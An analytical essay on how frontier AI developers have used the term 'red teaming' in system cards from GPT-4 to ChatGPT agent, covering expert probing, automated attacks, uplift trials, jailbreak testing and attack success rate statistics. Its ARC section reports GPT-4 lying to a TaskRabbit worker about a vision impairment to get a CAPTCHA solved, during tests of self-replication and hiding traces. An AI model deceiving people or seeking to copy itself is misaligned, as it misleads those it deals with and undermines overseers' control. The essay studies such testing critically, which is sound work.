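# What "red teaming" has meant in frontier AI system cards since GPT-4

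## What red teaming, system cards and uplift trials are

Red teaming means testing a plan, an organisation or a computer system by acting as its adversary. Companies that build large AI models took the term from the military and computer security, and many now use it in the documents they publish when they release a model. Typically, the company states that it, or experts it invited, red teamed the model before release.

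Two companies can both say they red teamed a model after doing very different things. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and its 2023 brief *What is Red Teaming?* describes one exercise from each of the four. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who judged whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions in bulk for another and used a third program to find the harmful replies, most of them offensive language. A reader who knew only that both models had been red teamed could not tell which developer had tested for biological risks, or which had relied on experts rather than software.

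### System cards and launch posts

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Some developers call theirs a model card. Because the developer writes the card, it decides how much to disclose about the testing, including testing by outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists details a developer might disclose, including which versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and a few examples that influenced decisions. Practice has varied. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises and found that there was no standard for reporting and that specific examples of the harmful behaviour were public for only half of them.

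A launch post is the shorter announcement published with the model. It mostly describes what the model does well, and if it mentions testing, it usually summarizes the system card in a line or two. Readers therefore need the card to assess a launch post's claim of red teaming. If the card adds no detail, there is no further public evidence for the claim.

### Where the term comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the term to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency had red teams attack classified computer systems to find their weaknesses, and computer security kept this sense of the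 term. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's defences. The military used the term more loosely, and a Defense Science Board task force, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), also counted playing devil's advocate as red teaming. The term therefore already had both a narrow and a wide sense when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming for AI.

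### Two papers from 2022

Researchers at two AI developers then applied the term to language models within months of each other, for quite different procedures.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something harmful. After every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the worse one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks. The researchers trained a scoring model on the paired replies and used its scores to make other models safer. Their definition of red teaming includes this repair step, covering both "manual or automated methods" of probing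 a model for harmful outputs and the changes made afterward so that the model avoids them.

The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some repeatedly filled in the same template to get through more paid tasks. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. A few workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but the researchers did not know whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers.

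Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, took people out of the attacking role altogether. They worked at DeepMind with Gopher, a language model of 280 billion parameters, and their procedure had three steps:

1. Gopher, as the attacker, wrote questions.
2. A chatbot version of Gopher answered them.
3. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained to recognise offensive text, marked the answers.

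In the simplest version, 3.7% of half a million questions, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply. When the researchers then rewarded the attacking model for success, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the model had settled on one formula that worked. A high rate from an automated attacker can therefore mean that it found a single weakness thousands of times. The Frontier Model Forum's summary of this work gives roughly 500,000 questions that elicited offensive responses, but Perez and colleagues count tens of thousands. The Forum seems to have mistaken the number of questions asked for the number that succeeded.

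Perez and colleagues concluded that people and programs find different failures, so neither method makes the other redundant. They compared their automatically generated questions with a set that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier study. Of the human questions, 36% were offensive, against 2.3% in the simplest automated version, so the software provoked failures in the chatbot with mostly innocent questions.

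### The definitions that followed

The developers' later definitions covered both procedures and much more. The Forum's 2023 brief defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Ganguli and colleagues had looked only for harmful outputs. The broader definition also covers tests of the knowledge a model contains, whether or not that knowledge would ever appear in its answers to customers. By including threats to infrastructure, it brings back the security work of the 1980s.

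OpenAI went further in November 2024, when a white paper by Ahmad and colleagues treated red teaming as an umbrella term for several methods. In manual testing, people write the prompts and assess the responses. In automated testing, AI models or templates generate the prompts, and classifiers sometimes grade the responses. Mixed methods combine the two. For example, people might write a small set of prompts, which software then expands. The paper also distinguishes internal teams, made up of the developer's own staff, from external ones. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a post from the same day, defines red teaming as using people or AI "to explore a new system's potential risks in a structured way". This definition doesn't mention an adversary, so almost any organised safety test would qualify, and a reader who meets the term in an OpenAI document cannot assume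 that anyone was playing an attacker.

### Four activities to keep apart

Since the word itself settles so little, it helps to have plainer names for what developers do under it.

In *expert probing*, people with relevant knowledge ask a model open-ended questions and describe what they find, mainly in words. The method is good at finding problems nobody had thought to look for, but poor at showing how common they are. Microsoft says in its case study for the Forum that its exploratory sessions did not replace measurement at scale.

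In *automated red teaming*, software writes or adapts attacks, usually with another language model, and a program scores them in bulk. The method follows the work of Perez and colleagues and produces rates and large counts. Its persistent weakness is a lack of variety. According to OpenAI, automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that fail.

(The crowdworkers of 2022 fit neither description well. People did the attacking, but they were not experts, and the output was a scored dataset.)

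An *uplift trial* is a controlled comparison of how well people do a harmful task with and without the model. Researchers often substitute a proxy, which is a harmless task that calls for similar skills. They divide participants into two groups, ideally at random, give one group the model and the other only the tools it would have had anyway, such as a search engine, and score the work of both. If 30% of the first group finish the task and 20% of the second do, the uplift is ten percentage points. Anthropic concluded from its 2023 biosecurity exercise that future models could speed up the misuse of biology relative to existing tools. That is a claim about uplift, but the exercise, as Anthropic describes it, was not an uplift trial, because it relied on experts' assessments of the model and had no second group working without it. The experts may well be right, but their judgement is weaker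 evidence than a measured difference, since an answer that impresses a specialist may not help a novice get any further.

*Work by outside contractors* is testing that a developer pays another organisation to do. The label "external" also covers academics, individual specialists and people who enter public contests for prizes. Contractors may define red teaming in their own way. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, participants at firms that test other companies' systems described it as simulating an adversary to find technical risks, while another participant compared it to internet content moderation.

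Contracting refers to who did the work, while expert probing, automated red teaming and uplift trials are kinds of work. One exercise can therefore carry two of these names. For example, an uplift trial can be run by a contractor or by the developer's own staff. OpenAI says that it engages outside experts in both manual and automated testing, so if a system card mentions only that an outside firm was involved, readers can't tell which method was used.

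### Safeguards off and safeguards on

For all of these activities, it also matters which version of the model people tested. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse: training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do. Developers often run it with the safeguards removed, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. Some use a helpful-only model, which is a version without refusal training. In a test of safeguards, the protections stay in place and testers try to get past them, usually with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse.

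Microsoft used the term "red teaming" for its tests of both GPT-4 and Bing Chat, the product it built on the model. More than 20 of its specialists first explored GPT-4 as OpenAI had supplied it, with no protections from Microsoft. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat with mitigations in place and still found new risks.

Results from one kind of test do not carry over to the other. Testing a model without safeguards does not show how strong the safeguards are, or whether the public could obtain the model's dangerous answers. OpenAI concedes that testing an early version without mitigations "would not necessarily test for gaps in the planned mitigations". An early version can also mislead as a measure of capability. Models that have not been through the later stages of training are harder to use and, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, may not show everything the finished model can do, so a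 reassuring result might not reflect the finished model's limits.

Cards do not always make clear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI writes in its o1 card that red teamers had various snapshots from early August to mid-September 2024, "at different stages of training and mitigation maturity", so a finding from the first week might concern a model that no customer ever used. A mention of jailbreaks also does not necessarily mean that red teamers were testing safeguards. Anthropic taught its biosecurity experts to jailbreak the model, and gave them an interface without the monitoring that its public products had, to measure what the model knew.

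### Attack success rates

When developers test safeguards with many attacks, they usually report an attack success rate. For single attempts, this is the share of attacks that succeed, such as the 3.7% in the simplest experiment by Perez and colleagues. Because attackers can try again after failing, some developers also report the rate at *k* attempts, which is the share of targets (such as harmful requests) for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeded.

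A simple formula connects the two. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

success rate at *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 5%, the rate is about 40% at ten attempts and above 99% at a hundred. A developer could truthfully say that the safeguard stops 95% of attacks, even though nearly anyone willing to try a hundred times would get past it.

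Attempts are often not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate over repeated attempts. Suppose two of ten harmful requests each succeed half the time and the other eight never do. The average success rate at one attempt is 10%, from which the formula predicts 65% at ten attempts. The true rate is 20%, because the other eight fail however often they are repeated. The formula can underestimate the rate when an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first. A rate that a developer measured at *k* attempts is therefore more reliable than one that a reader calculates from the rate at one attempt.

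Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded. The crowdworkers of 2022 reported succeeding in about 35% of their attacks. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 of those conversations and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale, 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure, and 0.55 when the attackers' own ratings were also left out, which is still a good deal of disagreement about whether an attack had worked.

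## GPT-4 in 2023, questioned by outside experts

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. In the months between, more than 50 outside experts questioned the model and reported what worried them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes their work, which was mostly expert probing. The card also covers measurements by OpenAI's own staff and a test of whether the model could copy itself, and OpenAI's labels do not always keep these activities apart. (OpenAI has edited the card since March 2023. The current text mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that came out later.)

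### The experts and the versions they tested

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to "qualitatively probe, adversarially test, and generally provide feedback on" GPT-4. Any careful user could do the last of these tasks. The experts were researchers and industry professionals, mainly from thirteen fields. Some fields, such as chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, concern serious misuse. Others, such as fairness, law, education and healthcare, have more to do with harm from ordinary use.

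It isn't clear how many people took part. The card and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, both give a figure of more than 50. But the card's acknowledgements list 41 testers, and OpenAI's later case study for the Frontier Model Forum also gives 41 as the number recruited. The rest may have preferred to stay anonymous, or the larger figure may include people who did other work.

The card focuses on two versions of the model. GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, shows the risks with minimal safeguards. GPT-4-launch, the version for release, had further training to make it helpful and harmless. OpenAI left out the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, because the experts had found it hard to use.

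OpenAI ran the testing in rounds. It first guessed which areas were riskiest, had experts test them, and adjusted the plan as findings came in. It repeated this process as it added protections, so the experts tested both a nearly unprotected model and safeguards still in development.

The experts do not seem to have tested the finished product. According to OpenAI, they had access to early versions and to precursors of GPT-4-launch. The only dated test of GPT-4-launch itself in the card is an internal one on 10 March 2023, four days before release. The more than 50 experts said to have tested GPT-4 therefore tested a series of related models, which may not have included the one customers received.

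### Descriptions from experts, rates from staff

OpenAI reports the experts' findings mainly in prose. For the section on weapons, red teamers examined nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. They tried a set of questions on both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that using GPT-4 shortened research, in some cases by several hours, without a loss of accuracy. They also found that many of GPT-4's answers, especially the longer ones, were vague, impractical or wrong.

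The comparison with search engines resembles an uplift trial, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people or questions it involved, how much time the model saved on average, or whether participants were randomly assigned. OpenAI concludes that the information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training, but reports no test with such people.

The card also includes some of the model's answers. OpenAI warns that these examples "are not zero-shot and are cherry picked", meaning that the prompts may have included examples or other preparation and that the answers are not a representative sample. One set shows how GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch replied to seven requests that drew harmful content from the early version. GPT-4-launch declined six of them and answered the seventh with a hostile remark about Jews. OpenAI notes that the launch version still has limitations.

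These pairs show that OpenAI's changes worked on most of the displayed requests. They are weaker evidence about other requests, partly because OpenAI used prompts written by its red teamers to train the model to refuse. The training data may have included the displayed requests or similar ones.

OpenAI also ran a separate exercise that it calls quantitative evaluation. Its staff, rather than the outside experts, used prompts designed to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and illicit advice, then used classifiers and human reviewers to identify the replies that contained such material. This let OpenAI estimate how likely each version of the model was to produce it and compare versions quickly during training.

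OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responds to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This is a relative reduction, so it does not show how often GPT-4 still complies. A fall from 50% to 9% and a fall from 5% to 0.9% are both reductions of 82%. The figure also appears in the launch post two paragraphs after the passage on the experts, where readers could mistake it for the experts' finding. On a public collection of sentence openings, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

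The two exercises were separate, but the experts' findings influenced what OpenAI measured. In an example from Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, and OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether one model could decrypt what another had encrypted.

### Footnote 7

OpenAI says it "informally" calls the experts' adversarial testing red teaming. It takes its definition from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can make claims that others can verify. The report defines red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often carried out by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. Because of the word "often", an exercise that doesn't imitate an attacker can still qualify. A US executive order on AI defined the term in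 very similar words later in 2023.

In the card's seventh footnote, OpenAI describes red teaming as probing its own organisation's capabilities and resilience to attacks. It says it also makes ample use of stress testing and boundary testing, which look for edge cases and other failures that could cause harm. By that distinction, much of the experts' work was not red teaming. For example, a researcher who checks whether the model's answers about minority groups are prejudiced is looking for a failure that ordinary users might encounter, not attacking anyone's defences.

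OpenAI concedes that the term can confuse readers and says it is "working to adopt clearer terminology", especially "to avoid false assurances". It attributes this advice to Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which the security firm Trail of Bits published a week before GPT-4's release. Khlaaf also commented on drafts of the card.

OpenAI doesn't say what a false assurance would be, but the computer security meaning of "red teaming" could create one. In that field, a customer who hears that a red team tested a system may reasonably assume that skilled people tried to break in, and that the defences held or someone fixed them. For GPT-4, the same claim could mean that a specialist questioned the model for some hours and wrote down what seemed worrying. A customer who assumed the security meaning would trust the model more than the testing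 justified.

In the same sentence, OpenAI says it will keep the term anyway, for simplicity and to match the language it had used with its collaborators. Those reasons are understandable, since the testers had joined something called a red team and Khlaaf's paper was a week old, but OpenAI put the warning in a footnote and used the ambiguous word throughout the main text. In a later footnote, OpenAI says it uses "red teamer" for everyone who did stress testing, boundary testing or red teaming.

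By November 2024, OpenAI no longer followed the footnote's distinction, and Ahmad and colleagues listed stress testing safeguards as one of the four goals of red teaming. Earlier that year, Feffer and colleagues had made the footnote's point more sharply, arguing that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

### What the testers told the Financial Times

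The card gives little idea of how much work each expert did. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the Financial Times, and reported that the experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those she interviewed were paid about $100 an hour.

If 50 people each spent 10 to 40 hours, the total was between 500 and 2,000 hours, and 2,000 hours is about one person's working year. Spread evenly over thirteen fields, that is roughly 40 to 150 hours per field. Anthropic's experts spent about 150 hours, the top of that range, on biosecurity alone that year.

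Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, acted as an adversary in the usual sense. He tried hard to get the model to persuade him to undergo conversion therapy, sometimes by taking on a persona, but the model resisted. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, compared the model's answers in English and Farsi. She found stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions, and a higher proportion of invented names, numbers and events in Farsi. Her work was closer to a quality check, and it revealed a problem that Farsi speakers could encounter without trying to misuse the model.

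Lauren Kahn, of the Council on Foreign Relations, examined how the model might assist a cyberattack on military systems and got more detailed answers than she had expected. She and other security testers told Murgia that the responses became considerably safer during the testing period. This independently supports OpenAI's account of repeated rounds, though it rests on the testers' impressions rather than a measurement.

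The article's account of chemistry is more alarming than the card's. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, said that he had used GPT-4, with access to outside sources of information, to suggest a new nerve agent, and that it had found a place to make it. OpenAI writes in the card that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The card's example of GPT-4 using chemistry tools involves a leukaemia drug, although OpenAI adds that someone could do the same with dangerous compounds. The two accounts may be compatible, because White's model had extra tools and suggesting a compound is easier than engineering one.

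The article also gives a false assurance when Murgia writes that the testers' findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public version. OpenAI claimed much less, describing its safeguards as "limited" and in some cases "brittle", and acknowledging that many risks remained.

OpenAI admits that it favoured testers with higher education or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. Ten of the 14 testers listed in Murgia's article had a US affiliation, and Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African on the team. OpenAI thinks these backgrounds probably influenced how testers interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also suspects that its way of finding testers favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

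### Whether GPT-4 could copy itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. A model with those abilities might be hard to shut down.

Since a language model only produces text, ARC wrote a simple program that allowed GPT-4 to act. The program ran code the model wrote, let it reason step by step, and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then gave this system a cloud server, a small sum of money and an account with a language model service, and tested whether it could make money, set up more copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included tricking a particular person with a message, installing another language model on a new server, making sensible plans, hiding traces of activity and hiring people online for simple jobs.

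In one episode that OpenAI describes in detail, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

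ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. The model succeeded at the TaskRabbit step but failed the test as a whole. OpenAI does not report how many times ARC tried each task or how often the model succeeded.

ARC had several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, that is, train them further for these tasks. It also did not have the final version, GPT-4-launch, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, two areas where weaknesses had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI writes that a reliable judgement about GPT-4-launch would require ARC to test that version and do its own fine-tuning. Yet the card's overview gives the conclusion that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously. If "the current model" means the one OpenAI was releasing, that conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

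The team that ran the test later became a separate organisation, METR. METR has said that its work should not be considered an audit of GPT-4, because it was an informal pilot, done under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access a proper evaluation would need. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the team, then called ARC Evals, reached a similar result but also concluded that better prompts and supporting software could make a significant difference.

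The test by ARC was a capability evaluation. ARC's researchers began with a specific question about what the model could do and built software to help it succeed. They weren't trying to get past the model's safeguards, and nobody played the role of an adversary.

OpenAI describes ARC's testing in different ways. In the card's overview, OpenAI calls it a "preliminary model evaluation". In the section on risky behaviour, OpenAI says that it gave ARC access "as a part of our expert red teaming efforts". In the next section, OpenAI separates ARC's tests from red teaming, describing what red teamers did "in addition to the tests conducted by ARC".

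OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the assessment of power-seeking, the wider risk that ARC was investigating, under adversarial testing by domain experts. The launch post mentions neither ARC nor self-replication, so it has no label for ARC's test. According to the post, OpenAI engaged experts in fields including "AI alignment risks" to "adversarially test the model". The post uses the term "red-teaming" only once, for a source of training data.

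### What the experts' findings can establish

One harmful answer proves that a model can give it. The examples in the card therefore show that GPT-4-early produced harmful content, even though OpenAI chose them and the testers were unrepresentative. OpenAI could start working on the problem without knowing how common it was.

Estimating how often a failure occurs also requires knowing how many attempts the testers made and how closely their questions resembled those of actual users. Five harmful answers in 20 conversations would be far more worrying than five in 20,000. The card provides neither piece of information for the experts' work. OpenAI says that the exercise "is not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks" and calls for more concrete measurements of how common such behaviours are.

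The experts' failures to find a problem are harder to interpret than their successes. OpenAI says that red teamers could not make the model engineer new biochemical substances, but it doesn't say how many times they tried. If they made 30 attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, they would still fail every time in about 4% of cases (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). Thirty failures would therefore suggest that the true rate was below about 10%, but could not show that it was zero. A tester with more skill or better tools might also have succeeded.

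Findings about one version may not hold for the next. Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4's ability to assist crime, told Murgia that testing has to continue after release because "things behave differently once they're actually in use". In the launch post, OpenAI said it would support the March version only until 14 June 2023 and would move customers to newer versions automatically unless they chose to stay on the old one.

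## GPT-4o to GPT-5, with more testers and reused attack prompts

Between GPT-4's release and August 2025, OpenAI recruited many more outside testers and gave them more kinds of work. The testers looked for unknown problems, attacked safeguards and compared candidate versions of a model. OpenAI also kept some of their prompts and used them to score other models. It called much of this red teaming but used other names for some very similar work.

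### GPT-4V, a model that could see

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that interprets images, became widely available in September 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) classes red teaming by outside experts as qualitative evaluation, separate from the scored tests. The experts worked much as GPT-4's testers had. Those with medical training questioned the model as a patient or a professional might, and found that it could answer a question about a scan correctly once and wrongly the next time. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was unfit for any medical function.

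People whom OpenAI did not call red teamers found similar errors. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people, had 16,000 users trying the model by September, and one of them reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that didn't exist. Catching that error is much the same as catching a wrong answer about a scan, but OpenAI reported the menu error under early access and the scan error under red teaming.

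OpenAI reused some earlier work to assess GPT-4V. It writes that GPT-4V "inherits" GPT-4's assessment for weapons and self-replication because image input did not meaningfully change what the model could do in those areas. To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI turned known text attacks into screenshots. It also ran a refusal test limited to disallowed text requests it already had, converted to screenshots. GPT-4V, with an added refusal system, refused all of them.

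### Four phases for GPT-4o

GPT-4o accepts speech, images and video, and it answers aloud about as quickly as a person would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external red teamers tested it in four phases between early March and late June 2024. Between them they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries.

| Phase | Testers | Version | What the testers worked with |
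|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Text and speech, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | With early safeguards | Images as input too, and some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Images as output too, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live speech and video in the iPhone app |

The phases add up to 170 places, so if the total was only a little over 100, many people took part more than once.

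In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's testers used final candidates in the app that customers would use, whereas the earlier phases ran through an internal tool. This corrected a weakness of the GPT-4 exercise, whose experts do not seem to have tried the finished product. OpenAI notes that external red teaming of the version for software developers was still going on when the card came out.

The range of languages also addressed OpenAI's own criticism of its GPT-4 red teaming, which it admitted had favoured testers with ties to English-speaking, Western countries. Red teamers noticed, for instance, that the model sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent, which a tester who knew only English would probably have missed. Coverage may still have been thinner than the figure of 45 languages suggests. With about a hundred testers, some languages probably had only one or two speakers, and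 testers may not have tested the model in every language they spoke.

OpenAI asked the red teamers to explore the model's capabilities, look for new risks and stress test the safeguards. So by August 2024, it had dropped the distinction made in GPT-4's footnote between stress testing and red teaming.

Yet some of the most structured work in the GPT-4o card is not labeled red teaming. In an uplift trial, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a special version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. OpenAI reports the trial under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing catastrophic risks, and used it in rating the model's biological risk as low. The card lists work by METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, under "third party assessments", although OpenAI had at one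 point described the work of METR's predecessor on GPT-4 as part of its expert red teaming.

### The voice that imitated its user

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI calls these instances rare and doesn't say whether an outside red teamer, an employee or someone else first heard one. A fraudster could deliberately use the same ability to impersonate someone.

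OpenAI responded by training the model to keep to approved voices, using recordings of them as examples of correct replies. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and cuts the reply off if the voice does not match the approved one. To test the classifier, OpenAI assembled samples of other preset voices and of human speakers, along with clips of the problem originally discovered, in which the model had used a voice from the prompt.

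OpenAI reports that the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it catches, was 1.0 both in English and in other languages. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI summarises the result as catching "100% of meaningful deviations" from the approved voice.

The testers had worried that the model imitated people. The 100% measures only how well a second program notices this. OpenAI does not report how often the model imitated users before or after the extra training, and it acknowledges that the weakness still exists in the model. The figure also depends on which deviations someone decided were "meaningful."

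Precision is even harder to carry over to real use, because it depends on how many of the test conversations contain a wrong voice. If half of them did, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier also interrupted about 4% of the normal ones. If only one real conversation in a thousand contained a wrong voice, the same 4% would produce about 40 false alarms for every wrong voice caught. OpenAI doesn't publish the share in its test, but it says that the system disconnects some conversations unnecessarily when people are not speaking English.

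### How a conversation becomes a test set

The voice classifier is one case of a wider practice. OpenAI says that the red teamers' data "motivated the creation of several quantitative evaluations", and that it sometimes reused the data itself. The conversion goes roughly like this:

1. A tester provokes a bad reply and records the conversation.
2. The developer keeps the tester's prompts and may add variations. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reran some of the material with different voices, and in some cases used what the testers had found to generate new examples.
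3. The developer chooses a rule for marking replies, such as whether the reply broke a policy or whether the model refused.
4. A model answers the stored prompts, and people or a grading program mark the answers.

The developer can then run the same test on every new version for very little money, and a lower score will show that an old problem has come back. Expert probing can't do this well because different experts will ask different things.

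OpenAI's results for GPT-4o also show what reused tests can miss. OpenAI had a speech program read existing text tests aloud and found that the model avoided unsafe replies 93% of the time in audio, against 95% in text. But synthetic speech is clean, and OpenAI warns that such tests may not capture background noise or people talking over each other. Elsewhere in the card, it reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour.

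Replaying old prompts can reveal only the kinds of failure that someone has already found. A set written for a text model, for example, contains nothing about voices. Stored prompts also can't change in response to a refusal, as a human tester would, and continue as if the old model were still answering. In a long conversation, the fifth message may make no sense after the new model's fourth reply, so the attack fails for a reason unrelated to safety. A good result may also reflect only training on the same prompts, as with the examples in GPT-4's card.

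Reusing only the prompts that worked can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose testers have 100 prompts that each work half the time against an old model. They try each one once and keep the 50 that worked. If the developer runs those 50 on the same model again, only about 25 will work. A new model that was no safer would therefore appear to have fixed half of the known failures. Developers can avoid this error by running the old model on the same set again and comparing the new model's score with that result.

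### Having people compare two models

Testers can also compare models directly. In the fourth phase, OpenAI had GPT-4o's red teamers assess the "comparative performance" of the final candidates, but it doesn't describe the procedure. One common method is blind pairwise comparison, in which a tester sees two models' replies to the same request, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the safer one. The crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues hired in 2022 made a similar choice at every turn of a conversation, but picked the more harmful reply.

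The usual result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. If testers prefer model A's reply to model B's in 65 of 100 comparisons, A's win rate is 65%. A win rate of 50% would mean that testers preferred neither model overall. A win rate doesn't show how many of A's replies were safe. Both models might have given dangerous help every time, with A's slightly less useful, or both might have refused every time, with A refusing more politely.

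Small samples also mislead. If two models are equally safe, one will often win anywhere from 40 to 60 of 100 independent comparisons. The real uncertainty is larger because comparisons by the same tester are usually not independent, since testers tend to favour certain topics and kinds of answers. Blinding helps only as long as testers can't recognise a model by its style.

### ChatGPT agent and its biology experts

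ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and work with a user's email or files. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as possibly able to help a novice cause severe biological harm and added matching safeguards. The "Red Teaming" section of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has only a few short paragraphs and names two areas of human red teaming, biological risk and prompt injection.

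Specialists in biology in fact tested the agent in at least four separate exercises, and OpenAI has a different name for each.

| Testers | Version | OpenAI's name for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a contractor in national security | Before safeguards | Structured expert probing campaign |
| Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Helpful-only | External assessment, including manual red teaming |
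| Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | Helpful-only | Expert deep dives |
| Sixteen experienced testers with relevant PhDs | With safeguards | Expert red teaming for jailbreaks |

Everyone but the last group measured capability. The seven experts in the deep dives each spent three to five hours with the agent and then filled in a survey. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could help graduate students with laboratory experience a great deal, but that some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. These are expert ratings of uplift, and no group worked without the agent for comparison. The experts also compared the agent with other models they knew, but not blind, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

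At SecureBio, two virologists did about ten hours of what OpenAI calls manual red teaming. They wanted partly to see how willing the agent was to answer dangerous questions, which is a strange thing to measure on a model without refusal training. During two of SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after one short step of reasoning, where it had previously searched and run code. It scored lower on those tests than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

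The sixteen specialists were the adversaries. OpenAI asked them to look for universal jailbreaks and other tactics a malicious user might try against the biological safeguards. OpenAI had already drawn up a taxonomy of biological information, under which the model must never give any help with weapons, or give detailed, practical help with research that could be turned to harm. The testers therefore had a much clearer definition of a successful attack than GPT-4's experts, who reported whatever seemed worrying.

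The technology site VentureBeat mixed these exercises up. It identifies the sixteen as members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and reports that their submissions revealed the model's ability to synthesize published literature on dangerous biology. This makes it seem that testers got the information past the agent's defences, but in the card, OpenAI credits the finding to the Signature Science experts, who used a version without safeguards. Those experts also found that the model gave no significant help in designing novel threats beyond what existing resources offered.

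### Reusing the biology prompts

OpenAI turned prompts from the specialists' jailbreak campaign into a test set. The agent replied safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, a model that OpenAI did not consider dangerous in biology. On a second set, which OpenAI filtered to resemble risky requests from real users, the agent scored 96.9%, so it failed about four times as often on the specialists' prompts. This difference is a good reason to employ specialists and to check who wrote the prompts before comparing two safety scores.

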